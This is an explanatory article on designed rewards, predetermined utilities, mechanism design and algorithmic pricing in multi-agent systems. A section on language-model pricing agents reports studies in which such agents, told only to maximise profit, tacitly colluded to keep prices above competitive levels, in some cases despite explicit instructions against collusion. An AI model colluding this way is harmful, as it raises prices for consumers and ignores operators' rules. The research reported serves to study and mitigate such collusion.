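# Designed rewards and predetermined utility functions in multi-agent systems

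## Agents, utility functions and who sets them

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers, or agents, that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. Examples include traders on a stock exchange and robots that share a warehouse floor. Predicting or steering such a system requires knowing what each agent is trying to achieve. In some systems the agents have aims before the design begins, while in others the designer sets those aims, which makes a different kind of mathematics useful.

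The designer of a multi-agent system can set the agents' utility functions in some cases but not in others. A trader on an exchange wants profit, and although the exchange can change how she trades by altering its fees, opening hours or order matching, she will still want profit. By contrast, a programmer who trains several programs to play a single interlocking rhythm, each on one drum, chooses what they are rewarded for. After every stroke, the program that played it receives a number, which is high if the stroke fell where the pattern needed one and low if it did not. Training adjusts the program to raise these numbers, so the scoring rule defines whatever goal the program has. If the programmer rewrites the rule and trains the program again, that goal changes.

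### The terms, on a small game

An agent is anything that chooses actions to try to raise a score, such as a person, a firm, a program or a robot. A joint action is the list of actions that all the agents take together. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that measures how good it is for one agent. A trader's utility function is predetermined because the designer of the exchange must take it as given. A programmed drummer has a designed reward, which the programmer wrote to bring about a chosen joint behaviour.

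In *Multiagent Learning Paradigms*, Tuyls and Stone give a table of utilities for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known small game. The police question two suspects, A and B, separately. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by confessing. The first number in each cell is A's utility and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
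| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A defects in either case, and so does B, who faces the same payoffs. They get 1 each, although both would prefer mutual cooperation, which would give them 3 each.

The joint action in which both defect is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a joint action from which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone. Paccagnan (2018), in *Distributed control and game design*, a doctoral thesis from ETH Zurich, gives the condition in a form equivalent to this one:

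uᵢ(a) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ), for every agent i and every action bᵢ open to it.

Here a is the joint action being tested, uᵢ is agent i's utility function, and a₋ᵢ is the actions of all the other agents in a. The condition covers only changes by one agent at a time. It therefore excludes the move from a utility of 1 each to 3 each, which would require both suspects to switch together.

The table omits the system objective, written G, which is the designer's own score for the joint action. Older papers call it "world utility", "global utility" or "welfare". If G is the sum of the two utilities, it is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does. The game doesn't require that choice, and a detective who wants two confessions would use a different G, one that is highest at the equilibrium. Wolpert and Tumer (1999) make the same point about national economies in *An Introduction to Collective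 Intelligence*. An observer may declare gross domestic product to be the world utility of a capitalist economy, but that score comes from outside the economy.

### Utility and reward

In its basic form, a utility function only ranks outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of an agent that prefers a to b and b to c. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, as do 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. Both 5s in the table above could be changed to 500s without changing the equilibrium. The sizes of the numbers matter when outcomes depend on chance, because an agent weighing a gamble needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. Utilities that include this information are called cardinal.

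In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, an agent acts at each time step and receives a number called a reward. The training procedure tries to increase the total reward over time. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, treat an agent's utility as the sum of its rewards over all time steps. Tuyls and Stone do the same but allow a discount that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. On this reading, utility ranks whole histories rather than single steps.

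A programmer has to set the sizes of rewards correctly, not just their order. Suppose one run of a program earns 3 and then 0, and another earns 2 and then 2. The totals are 3 and 4, so the second run is better. Squaring every reward keeps the individual rewards in the same order but changes the totals to 9 and 8, so the program learns to prefer the first run.

"Reward" and "utility" are interchangeable when the game lasts one step, or when an agent's current action can't affect its later rewards, because raising each reward then raises the total. Two suspects who play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times and remember past rounds don't meet the second condition, since a defection that earns 5 in one round may make the partner stop cooperating in the next. Wolpert and Tumer needed to substitute reward for utility in simulated agents that choose each week which night to visit a bar. They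 proved, under what they call mild assumptions, that suitably designed weekly rewards also lead to the best score for the whole run.

Utility and reward also differ in where they come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many economists follow Paul Samuelson in defining an agent's utility as whatever its behaviour consistently makes more probable. An analyst infers the trader's utility from her trades. The drummer's reward is a line of code written before it played anything, and a badly trained drummer may do little to increase that reward. In that case, the reward function differs from the utility function an observer would infer from its playing.

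### The forward problem and the inverse problem

Wolpert and Tumer worked at NASA's Ames Research Center on systems with little or no central control, such as constellations of communication satellites. They write that traditional game theory addresses a "forward problem", which is to start from each agent's own utility, called its private utility, and work out "the state of a MAS [multi-agent system] that will ensue". They study the inverse problem, in which the designer chooses the private utilities and tries "to induce as high a value of world utility as possible".

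Write u for the list of all the agents' utility functions and NE(u) for the set of Nash equilibria they give rise to. Then:

Forward problem: given u, find NE(u).

Given G and a set U of utilities that the designer may assign, the inverse problem is to find the u in U that maximizes the smallest value of G(a) over all a in NE(u).

Two parts of the second formula come from later authors. The requirement that even the worst equilibrium be good follows Paccagnan, who looks for utilities under which any equilibrium recovers a large fraction of the best possible welfare. Wolpert and Tumer's question is looser and more practical, since it concerns what learning programs end up doing. The set U follows Marden and Wierman. Their paper *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems* describes the task as assigning utility functions within an "admissible" design space. The formula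 also requires every u in U to have at least one equilibrium. This restricts U, because some games have none unless agents may choose their actions at random.

The suspects' table illustrates both problems. For two people with those utilities, the forward problem has one answer, mutual defection, with a sum of 2. Now suppose two programs play and their programmer wants the sum to be 6. One solution is to make each program's reward the sum itself. A program that switches alone from mutual cooperation then lowers its reward from 6 to 5, and one that switches alone from mutual defection raises its reward from 2 to 5, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. A cruder rule, which gives 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting whatever the other program does, works equally well.

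The inverse problem can have many solutions, and the formula does not determine which one to use. Wolpert and Tumer choose based on which rewards an agent can learn from. In a large system, an agent rewarded with the full system objective can hardly detect the effect of its own action. Wolpert and Tumer therefore favour a difference reward, which is the system objective minus its value with that agent's action removed or replaced by a default.

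For the drummers, U may contain any utility function the programmer can write down, but for the trader it contains only the one she arrived with, so the inverse problem reduces to the forward one. A designer who dislikes the resulting outcome then has to change the rules and payments around her, which is what mechanism design does. Wolpert and Tumer wrote that no neighbouring field, including mechanism design, directly addressed the inverse problem. That is fair only if the problem means choosing the utilities themselves, because mechanism design also works backwards from a desired outcome. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda, describes it as game theory run in reverse.

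Designers differ in how much control they have over agents' utility functions. In their 1999 survey, Wolpert and Tumer contrast an anti-trust regulator, who can only add incentives to the "organic" utility people already have, with the designer of a computer system, who can set the agents' entire "psychology". They also list road traffic as a possible application, but warn that drivers are human and their preferences relatively inflexible.

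According to *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), the designer in a multi-agent AI system is either the human who builds the system or a higher-order agent that designs the rules by which the other agents coordinate. The higher-order agent may well be pursuing a reward that someone else wrote.

### Strategic agents and programmable machines

Paccagnan's thesis has two halves, on "strategic agents" and "programmable machines". His example for the strategic half is a ride-hailing platform such as Uber or Lyft. Drivers wait in whichever neighbourhood earns them the most money, while the operator might want some minimum coverage of the whole city. However good the operator's rules are, drivers need a reason to follow them, while a swarm of drones on a rescue mission does not.

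Paccagnan puts privately owned self-driving cars on the strategic side, so the distinction is not between people and machines. Each car serves an owner who wants to arrive quickly, and a traffic authority has to accept that aim just as it would if a person were driving.

The authority can instead cap the number of drivers on a road, as Paccagnan did in a simulation of the German city of Oldenburg. Sixty drivers crossed a network of 175 junctions, each trying to keep travel time down without straying far from a preferred route. One road drew 10 per cent of them, and they queued there for 7.28 minutes. When Paccagnan capped the road at 3 per cent of the drivers, the queuing time fell to 1.42 minutes and visibly rose along the alternative route. The drivers kept the same objectives but took the cap into account.

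Paccagnan uses game theory differently for programmable machines. He stresses that these agents are not competing units and that the theory is "a mere set of tools" for deriving control programs. The designer assigns each machine a utility function, then picks a learning procedure that leads the machines to an equilibrium. Paccagnan argues that these systems are too large, too spread out and too constrained by privacy for central orders, and that game theory already offers learning procedures that run locally, without a common clock, and withstand disturbances. He grants that using an equilibrium may still look artificial, since a designer who controls every machine might seem able to compute the best joint action and order the machines to take it.

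Problems with designed rewards and problems with predetermined utility functions differ in what the designer is free to set, but the mathematics is largely the same. *Utility and mechanism design in multi-agent systems* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2022) describes how to design or influence agents' preferences so that local optimisation produces good system behaviour, and applies this single approach to both drivers and delivery drones.

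Tuyls and Stone classify learning systems by how much of the system is "in our control". In individual learning, the designer controls one agent, such as a program that bids in a marketplace for one client, and others control the remaining agents. In population learning, the designer controls a large number of simple agents and how they interact. Protocol learning applies to a designer such as an auction house, which cannot control its bidders, who may be irrational to varying degrees, but can adjust the reserve price, sell the lots together or one after another, and change how the winner and the price are determined.

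These classes do not specify who sets the utilities. The bidding agent's programmer controls everything about how it learns, but the client supplies its aim, which is the client's profit. The drummers are closest to what Tuyls and Stone call online reinforcement learning towards social welfare, in which the designer trains all the agents and wants to maximize the sum of their utilities. Tuyls and Stone classify this setting as individual learning, although the designer controls every agent, and they concede that the distinctions are "quite fuzzy" in practice. Their scheme is most useful as a reminder that a designer might set the learning procedure, the pairing of agents and what each agent can observe, as well as the reward.

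### Selfish and cooperative aims

A predetermined utility function need not be selfish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a payoff as a player's evaluation of a consequence, which may be money, winning or a feeling of guilt. A trader who gives all her gains to a hospital still has a utility function that the exchange must take as given.

Unselfish aims do not guarantee a good result. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an army of brave soldiers, each of whom would prefer that all stand and fight. A soldier may still reason that if the line is going to hold, it will probably hold without him, and that if it is going to break, he will die for nothing. If they all reason this way, the whole army runs, which none of them wanted. Armies that shoot deserters change the consequences of running away without changing the soldiers' preferences.

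Designed rewards don't have to make agents cooperate. A programmer who trains two chess programs against each other may write a reward of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. These rewards are exactly opposed by design, because the programmer wants strong players and expects hard opponents to produce them. Co-evolution, one of the methods Tuyls and Stone describe, allows the same arrangement on a larger scale. Each program's fitness depends on how it fares against other programs, and the fitter ones replace the rest.

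Even a designer who wants agents to cooperate may do better without giving them a shared score. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) reports significantly better guarantees for the collective result when the agents' utilities differ from the system objective than when they match it.

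## Utility functions fixed in advance: the trader who maximises profit

A "fixed" utility function can be one that the designer cannot rewrite, one that the agent would keep after moving to another system, or one that the designer may not know. A human trader's utility function meets all three conditions fairly well. Those of other agents meet only some of them, and only the first condition makes a utility function predetermined.

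### Testing the conditions on the trader

A higher fee doesn't change the trader's wish for profit, because the exchange controls the function that turns orders into money but not her utility function, which determines how much she values that money. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, describe the same division from the trader's side, where she chooses her own orders but not the rule that governs everyone's. As an example of an aim that conflicts with the system objective, they give a dealer who could earn more by widening the gap between buying and selling prices, which makes it expensive for others to trade on what they know.

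The trader would also keep her aim if she moved to an exchange in another city. A programmer who rewards an artificial drummer for filling the gaps in one particular rhythm would have to write a new reward for a different ensemble. Portability is good evidence that an aim did not come from the system's designer, but an aim can come from elsewhere without being portable. A saleswoman may care about her rank within her present team and forget about it when she changes jobs. Anyone designing a system that she uses this year still has to take that concern as given.

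The exchange sees the trader's orders but has to guess how much a share is worth to her. If she bids 50, it might be worth 51 to her or 80, and she has good reason to keep that to herself. Often a designer knows the form of the utility function but not every number in it. For example, a regulator may be sure that a firm wants profit but not know its costs. The designer's rules then have to work for many possible utility functions or give agents a reason to reveal theirs. But utility functions can be fixed in advance without being hidden from the designer. In the game below, the sellers' aims are fixed and everyone knows every number.

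### A pricing game

Two sellers, A and B, each choose a high or a low price. The first number in each cell is A's profit and the second is B's.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| **A prices low** | 12, 3 | 6, 6 |

The low price is dominant, meaning that it earns a seller more whatever the other seller does. It earns 12 rather than 10 against a high price, and 6 rather than 3 against a low one. In a single round, both sellers therefore price low and earn 6 each, even though, as in the prisoner's dilemma, both would do better if they cooperated, here by pricing high and earning 10 each.

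Now let the game continue with no known end. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, says how much a unit of profit in the next round is worth today. Suppose each seller follows a strategy that economists call grim trigger: price high until somebody prices low, then price low for ever. A seller facing this strategy can compare two streams of profit:

Keep the price high: 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

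Cut the price now: 12 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 12 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both values by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the price high is at least as good as cutting it when 10 ≥ 12 − 6δ, or δ ≥ 1/3. At δ = 1/2, keeping the price high is worth 20 and cutting it is worth 18, so the seller keeps it high. At δ = 1/5, the values are 12.5 and 13.5, so she cuts it. The threat is credible because a seller whose rival will price low forever can do no better than price low too.

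In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) give the general threshold for δ as the gain from cheating (here 12 − 10) divided by the gap between the cheating profit and the competitive profit (12 − 6). They also derive the threshold when a seller notices a rival's price cut only with probability ρ, which is 2/(2 + 4ρ) with the numbers above. If sellers miss half of all cuts, δ has to be at least 1/2.

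Repetition changes the prediction and makes it less definite, even though the profits in the table and each seller's wish for profit stay the same. Pricing low for ever remains an equilibrium at every discount factor. Sufficiently patient sellers could also take turns at the low price, earning 12 and 3 alternately for an average of 7.5. Results known as folk theorems establish that, with enough patience, almost any feasible pair of average profits can be sustained in equilibrium if each seller gets more than the 6 it can secure alone. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that this theory describes the outcomes sellers can sustain but does not predict which one a particular learning process will reach.

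Learning does not necessarily narrow the range. *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality* (Cartea, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proves a folk theorem for players who learn as they play and sometimes make mistakes. It covers potential games, in which a single function records every player's gain from changing its own action, and the pricing game above is one of these. For any permitted payoff, players who are patient, remember enough and err rarely enough have some chance of learning strategies whose average payoff is close to it. That chance may be small, so the theorem doesn't show that collusion is likely. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* obtains a similar result for a wider class of games and several learning rules, again with a wide range of possible outcomes.

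### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Since theory leaves the outcome open, researchers have run the experiment. In the best-known version, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program used Q-learning, an old and simple form of reinforcement learning. It could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices of the previous round. For each of the 225 possible memories and each of the 15 prices it kept an estimate of the discounted profit to come, which makes 3,375 estimates. After every round it updated the one it had just used:

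new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor δ was 0.95. The programs set prices at random at first and experimented less over time. They had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate with each other.

Calvano and colleagues measured profit gain, which is 0 when the sellers earn the competitive profit of a single round and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist controlling both. In the pricing game above, where those profits are 6 and 10, an average profit of 9 would be a gain of 0.75. The programs' profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, each tested in 1,000 sessions.

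High prices might only mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its price as well, and both then raised their prices again, usually returning to the earlier level within five to seven rounds. The program that cut first ended up worse off in more than 95 per cent of cases. Grim trigger never appeared, probably because programs that experiment would soon have set it off by accident and been stuck with low prices. Patience mattered much as the theory predicts. When δ fell to 0.35, a little below the grim-trigger threshold of about 0.40 in this market, the gain dropped to 0.16, and the coarse grid of prices could account for most of that.

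The weakest part of the result is that, at typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or some 590 days at one price a minute, although their prices began to rise much earlier. Researchers also dispute what such experiments detect. In reviewing the debate, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites studies that trace seemingly collusive prices to insufficient experimentation, and another in which the outcome depends on whether a program also learns from the prices it did not choose. *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) reports that even simple learners with no information about the game or their competitors can end up colluding. Threats cannot explain collusion between such programs, since they may have no way to detect that a rival exists.

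Other learning rules usually lead to competition, at least in a harsher market. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learners in a game where the sellers' goods are identical and the cheaper seller takes every customer. Of the 21 pairings that did not involve a rule called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. UCB tries whichever option looks best after an allowance for uncertainty, and two UCB sellers kept their price 93 per cent of the way from cost to the highest price allowed. All of these programs were trying to raise their own profit, so someone who knew only their utility functions could not have told the UCB market from the others.

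### Sellers run by language models

A firm that uses a language model as its pricing agent can instruct it to maximize profit. Fish and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 in the market that Calvano's team had used. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the agents set high prices without any instruction to collude, and small changes in the wording of the prompt affected how high those prices were. Prices rose significantly when the experimenters inserted statements about the risk of price wars into the agents' written reasoning, so such reasoning seems to have contributed to the high prices.

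Language models also settle on a price far sooner than Q-learners. Keppo and colleagues used a mid-sized DeepSeek-R1 model and told each seller how much to value future profit. In all ten runs, two patient sellers (δ = 0.95) settled on a price, after about 195 rounds on average. The price was 22 per cent above the competitive level. Two sellers told to value only present profit ended at the competitive price, and a patient seller facing a short-sighted one ended 10 per cent above it. The pattern fits the threshold argument, although no one gave the agents the theory or the demand formula.

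Three patient sellers charged even more than two, at 36 per cent above the benchmark, but four charged only 11 per cent above it and five only 3 per cent. Keppo and colleagues conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion. This is probably too strong, because they measured every case against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Lee puts it at $1.33 for four sellers in the standard version of this market. The $1.63 that Keppo's four sellers charged would be about 23 per cent above that.

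Lee's own experiment also had four sellers, and it gives less reason to rely on the number of sellers. He took the cheapest model from each of four companies, gave them all the same instruction to maximize long-run profit, and ran each market 20 times for 200 rounds. Four copies of Claude captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopolist, four copies of Gemini 72 per cent, four of DeepSeek 24 per cent, and four of GPT zero. The GPT sellers weren't competing, though; their prices drifted above the monopoly level, which drove customers away and hurt the sellers as well.

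In mixed markets, Gemini raised the price but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. Gemini's price was the highest both at the start and after the market settled. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. The Q-learners had punished undercutting much more strongly, so it is harder to argue that the threat of punishment kept prices high in these markets.

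Explicit orders not to collude have had mixed effects. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026) ran a small DeepSeek-R1 model for 300 rounds in a two-seller market with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.93. Told only to maximize profit, the agents charged $1.67 on average, for a profit gain of 0.44. Told also to avoid both deliberate and tacit collusion, they charged $1.90, but their profit gain fell to 0.19. Higher prices with lower profits look like the result of confusion rather than strategy. GPT-5.4 did better, with its profit gain falling from 0.20 by default to 0.00 under the same instruction. Riemer and colleagues argue that reasoning agents are predisposed to collude, but their GPT-5.4 result suggests that, in at least some models, a simple instruction can remove this tendency.

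Prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to the market. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents that received the raw history of both sellers' prices and set one price per round could keep prices high, even when the cheaper seller took every customer. Agents that received a summary of past results and assigned probabilities to prices every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced copies of themselves.

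Simulated traders behave similarly to these sellers. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) models a financial market in which speculators with private information trade by reinforcement learning. The speculators sustained profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent, and prices became less efficient as a result. There is less evidence from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

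### Traders that bid at random

If sellers with the same aim can end up with such different prices, the rules may influence prices more than the aim does. Gode and Sunder tested an extreme version of this idea in 1993 by removing the aim. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), they asked how much of a market's performance comes from intelligence and the profit motive and how much from market discipline.

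Gode and Sunder used a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. They first ran the market with human traders as a baseline, then replaced them with programs that named prices at random, which they called zero-intelligence traders. One version could name any price, while the other was barred from prices at which it would lose money, so a buyer who valued the good at 100 never bid more than 100.

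The measure was allocative efficiency, the traders' total profit as a share of the largest total possible. Random traders who were barred from trading at a loss came close to full efficiency, and their scores were "virtually indistinguishable" from those of markets with human traders, according to *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021).

For example, suppose two buyers value a good at 100 and 70, and two sellers have costs of 60 and 90. The best outcome is a single trade between the buyer at 100 and the seller at 60, for a total gain of 40. Any price between 60 and 100 only divides that gain between them. The no-loss limit rules out every harmful trade, but it permits a poor result in which the buyer at 100 trades with the seller at 90 and the buyer at 70 trades with the seller at 60, for a total gain of 20. The auction favours the highest bid and the lowest ask, though,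 and a buyer who may bid up to 100 will usually outbid one who must stop at 70.

*Efficient allocations in double auction markets* (Pennanen, 2020) gives theoretical support. It shows that if traders bid without strategy, repeated double auctions converge to an allocation that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. The traders don't need to be clever, but they do have preferences and bid according to them.

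Later criticism has mostly concerned how much Gode and Sunder really removed from their traders. *Econophysics* (2009), a review of market models, objects that the constraints built into the traders' demand are enough to explain the results. The comparison between the two kinds of random trader supports this. Both used the same auction, but the unlimited traders' prices were, as *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) puts it, "nothing more than noise". The difference came from the limit, which includes each trader's private value or cost, a good part of what a utility function would have supplied.

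Efficiency is also an easy measure to do well on, because it ignores who gets the gains. Gode and Sunder noted that profit dispersion, which compares each trader's profit with what it should earn at equilibrium, was higher among the random traders than among people. They recommended it as the better sign of intelligence. The no-loss limit also restricts which markets the model can describe. *Exploring Narrative Economics* (2020) observes that traders who never pay more than an asset's intrinsic value cannot inflate its price. To get price inflation, Duffy and Ünver let their traders spend up to the cash they held and gave them some memory of recent prices.

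So the rules of a double auction can affect the total gain from trade more than the traders' utilities do. The rules have less effect on how that gain is divided, and those of a double auction are unusually helpful.

### Whether traders really maximize profit

Real traders do not simply maximize profit. Most people dislike risk, and a trader at a bank is paid a salary and a bonus rather than the profit itself. Both facts can change her decisions. For example, she might have to choose between a certain 100 and an even chance of 0 or 220. A profit maximizer gambles, because the gamble is worth 110 on average. If her utility is the square root of the money, she takes the certain 100, because its utility is 10 and the gamble's expected utility is about 7.4.

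A bonus can instead encourage the trader to take bets that lose the bank money on average. Suppose she receives a tenth of any profit and bears none of the losses. A bet with an even chance of winning 100 or losing 150 costs the bank an average of 25 before her bonus and pays her an average of 5.

In the one-round pricing game, treating utility as profit does not change the prediction as long as utility rises with profit, because a seller still prefers 12 to 10 and 6 to 3. The simplification matters more in the repeated game. If each seller's utility is the square root of the round's profit, the threshold for δ falls from 0.33 to about 0.30. Bonuses can have a much larger effect. A pricing manager who gets a fixed bonus only in rounds with a profit of 12 will undercut a high-pricing rival however patient she is, because she gets no bonus when both sellers price high. If the bonus starts at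 a profit of 10, she gains nothing by undercutting, and high prices can hold at any discount factor.

The goal of maximising profit also doesn't specify patience, since two firms can want profit equally but differ in how long they are willing to wait for it. Keppo and colleagues told some sellers to be patient and others to be short-sighted, with no other difference between them. They describe the choice of horizon as a governance decision that the firm makes when it configures its agent.

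The objection therefore counts against predictions that rest on profit alone, especially in repeated play. The exchange must still treat the trader's utility function as fixed, because it cannot change her wish for money, her dislike of risk or her bonus contract. Her employer, the bank, can change the contract, so the bank has designed part of what the exchange must take as given.

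## Changing rules and payments when the agents' aims are fixed

A designer who cannot change what agents want can still change what happens when they act. For example, an exchange decides which orders trade and at what price, and a city decides what it costs to drive on a road. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies such choices. A mechanism consists of the rules and payments that turn the agents' actions into outcomes. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Leonid Hurwicz, who began the field in 1960, described a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. In an auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets the goods and who pays what.

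Much of the theory assumes that agent i's utility has the form

uᵢ = vᵢ(x) − pᵢ

where x is the outcome, vᵢ(x) is what that outcome is worth to the agent in money, and pᵢ is what the agent pays. Economists call such a utility function quasi-linear. The designer has to take vᵢ as given and usually doesn't know it, but can choose how x and pᵢ depend on what the agents do.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) applies this division to a simulated market of language-model traders. Each trader makes one good at a cost of 1 per unit and gains 3 for each unit of the other two goods it consumes. Under every mechanism, the experimenters prompt it to maximise its own total utility, "not the group's welfare, not market health, not fairness". They change only the block of text that describes the mechanism in force, such as mediation, and leave that block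 empty in the baseline.

### Making honesty the best bid

Suppose three people bid for a painting that is worth 10, 7 and 4 to them. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, the first bidder gets the painting for 7 and gains 3. Any other bid above 7 would also have won her the painting for 7, and a bid below 7 would have lost it. The second bidder could win only by bidding more than 10, and she would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to her.

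The argument works for any values. Let p be the highest of the other bids. A bidder with value v gets v − p if she wins and 0 if she loses, so she wants to win when v is above p and lose when it is below. Bidding v ensures both, even if she doesn't know p. Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, and a mechanism with this property is incentive-compatible in the sense Hurwicz introduced in 1972. A weaker, Bayesian version requires only that honesty be best on average, given an agent's beliefs about the others and assuming they are honest too.

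If the winner instead pays her own bid, an honest bidder never gains anything, so everyone bids less than her value. If each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, independently of the others, each of the three bidders offers two-thirds of her value in equilibrium, and the one with a value of 10 bids 6.67. Now suppose the auctioneer asks the bidders for their values and bids two-thirds of each reported value on their behalf. A bidder who reported 9 rather than 10 would in effect be bidding 6, which she could have done before and chose not to. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new auction and leads to the same outcome as the old one.

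By the revelation principle, any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism can also come from an incentive-compatible direct mechanism, where agents report their private information. A designer looking for the best mechanism can therefore search only among direct mechanisms.

The principle guarantees one good equilibrium but doesn't rule out bad ones. In the second-price auction, suppose the person who values the painting at 4 bids 20 and the others bid nothing. She gets it free, and neither of the others can gain by outbidding her, because they would have to pay 20. This is also a Nash equilibrium, although honest bidding dominates all three bids. In 1977, Eric Maskin gave the first general answer to the question of when a designer can make every equilibrium optimal.

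### Charging each agent for the loss it causes

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to almost any collective decision. Agents report their values, and the mechanism picks the outcome x* with the highest reported total. Agent i then pays

pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*)

The first term is the most the other agents could get in total without i, and the second is the total they actually get. The difference is the loss that i's presence causes them. The winner of the painting pays 7 − 0 = 7, because the second bidder would have won it without her. The two losers each pay nothing, because the others get a total of 10 whether or not that loser takes part.

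When several goods are sold, winners can pay different amounts. Suppose an auctioneer sells a cup and a saucer. The first bidder values the pair at 10 and either piece alone at nothing, the second values the cup at 7, and the third values the saucer at 4. The second and third bidders win because splitting the pair between them gives the highest total value, 11. Without the second bidder, the others could have had a total value of 10. With her, they get 4, so she pays the difference of 6. By the same calculation, the third bidder pays 3, leaving each winner with a gain of 1.

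Honesty is dominant because agent i's value minus its payment equals the total value of x* to everyone minus a term that agent i cannot influence. This payoff is closely related to the difference reward. Each agent, though as selfish as before, therefore wants the outcome with the highest total, and the mechanism will choose that outcome if the agent reports its own values truthfully.

The seller receives only 9 for the cup and saucer, although the losing bidder would have paid 10. The mechanism is also vulnerable to the kind of collusion seen in the pricing experiments. If the second and third bidders both claim a value of 10, they win the pair and each pays 10 − 10 = 0. Honesty is best for an agent acting alone, whatever the others report, but two agents can do better by lying together.

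Reporting can also become unmanageable. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) point out in *K-Implementation* that a truthful bidder in an auction of m goods has to communicate 2ᵐ numbers, one for each possible bundle. With 20 goods, that is more than a million.

### Limits of rules and payments

Suppose a town is considering a bridge that costs 18 and is worth 10, 7 and 4 to its three residents. The bridge is worth building because its total value is 21. In the version of the mechanism that Clarke and Groves devised for such projects, each resident pays the cost minus what everyone else says the bridge is worth. The payments are 7, 4 and 1, so each resident gains 3, the town's entire surplus. That makes everyone want the right decision, but the payments total only 12, so the town has to find another 6. In other cases the mechanism can collect too much. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of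 Sciences, sharing out the excess would destroy the incentive to be honest, while throwing it away would be inefficient.

In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed a mechanism that balances the budget by requiring only Bayesian incentive compatibility. Participation must be compulsory, because some people would rather stay out once they know their own values. If a public project needs unanimous consent, the chance of funding it tends to zero as the number of people grows, even in an example where everyone knows that the project could make them all better off. The Academy's survey suggests that this may help to explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French ones, which required unanimity. That explanation is plausible, although the villages must have differed in other ways too.

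The same difficulty arises even when two people trade one good. Suppose a buyer values a bicycle at 10 and its owner values it at 7, and neither knows the other's value. Under the VCG payments, the buyer would pay 7 and the owner would receive 10, so a third party would have to supply the other 3. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if it is uncertain in advance whether the trade is worth making, no incentive-compatible mechanism can be efficient, balance its budget and leave both parties willing to take part. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* applies the result to negotiations over energy improvements to buildings, and concludes that researchers should ask which of these properties to give up and what would be lost by doing so. The problem is less severe in larger markets. Double auctions, which did so well with random traders,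 use private information more efficiently as the number of traders rises.

All of these results allow payments and assume that agents value money in a simple way. Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that without that assumption, in quite general settings, the only dominant-strategy mechanism is dictatorship, in which one agent chosen beforehand always gets its favourite outcome.

When software bids for people, honest reporting is not enough either, because the software may lack information about the preferences of its principal, the person or firm it acts for. No payment rule can elicit information that the software doesn't have. Chen and colleagues cite Project Swap, an Anthropic experiment in which agents traded books for 201 people. Participants ended with books that scored 0.55 on their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable, and imprecise representation of their preferences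 accounted for 85 per cent of the shortfall.

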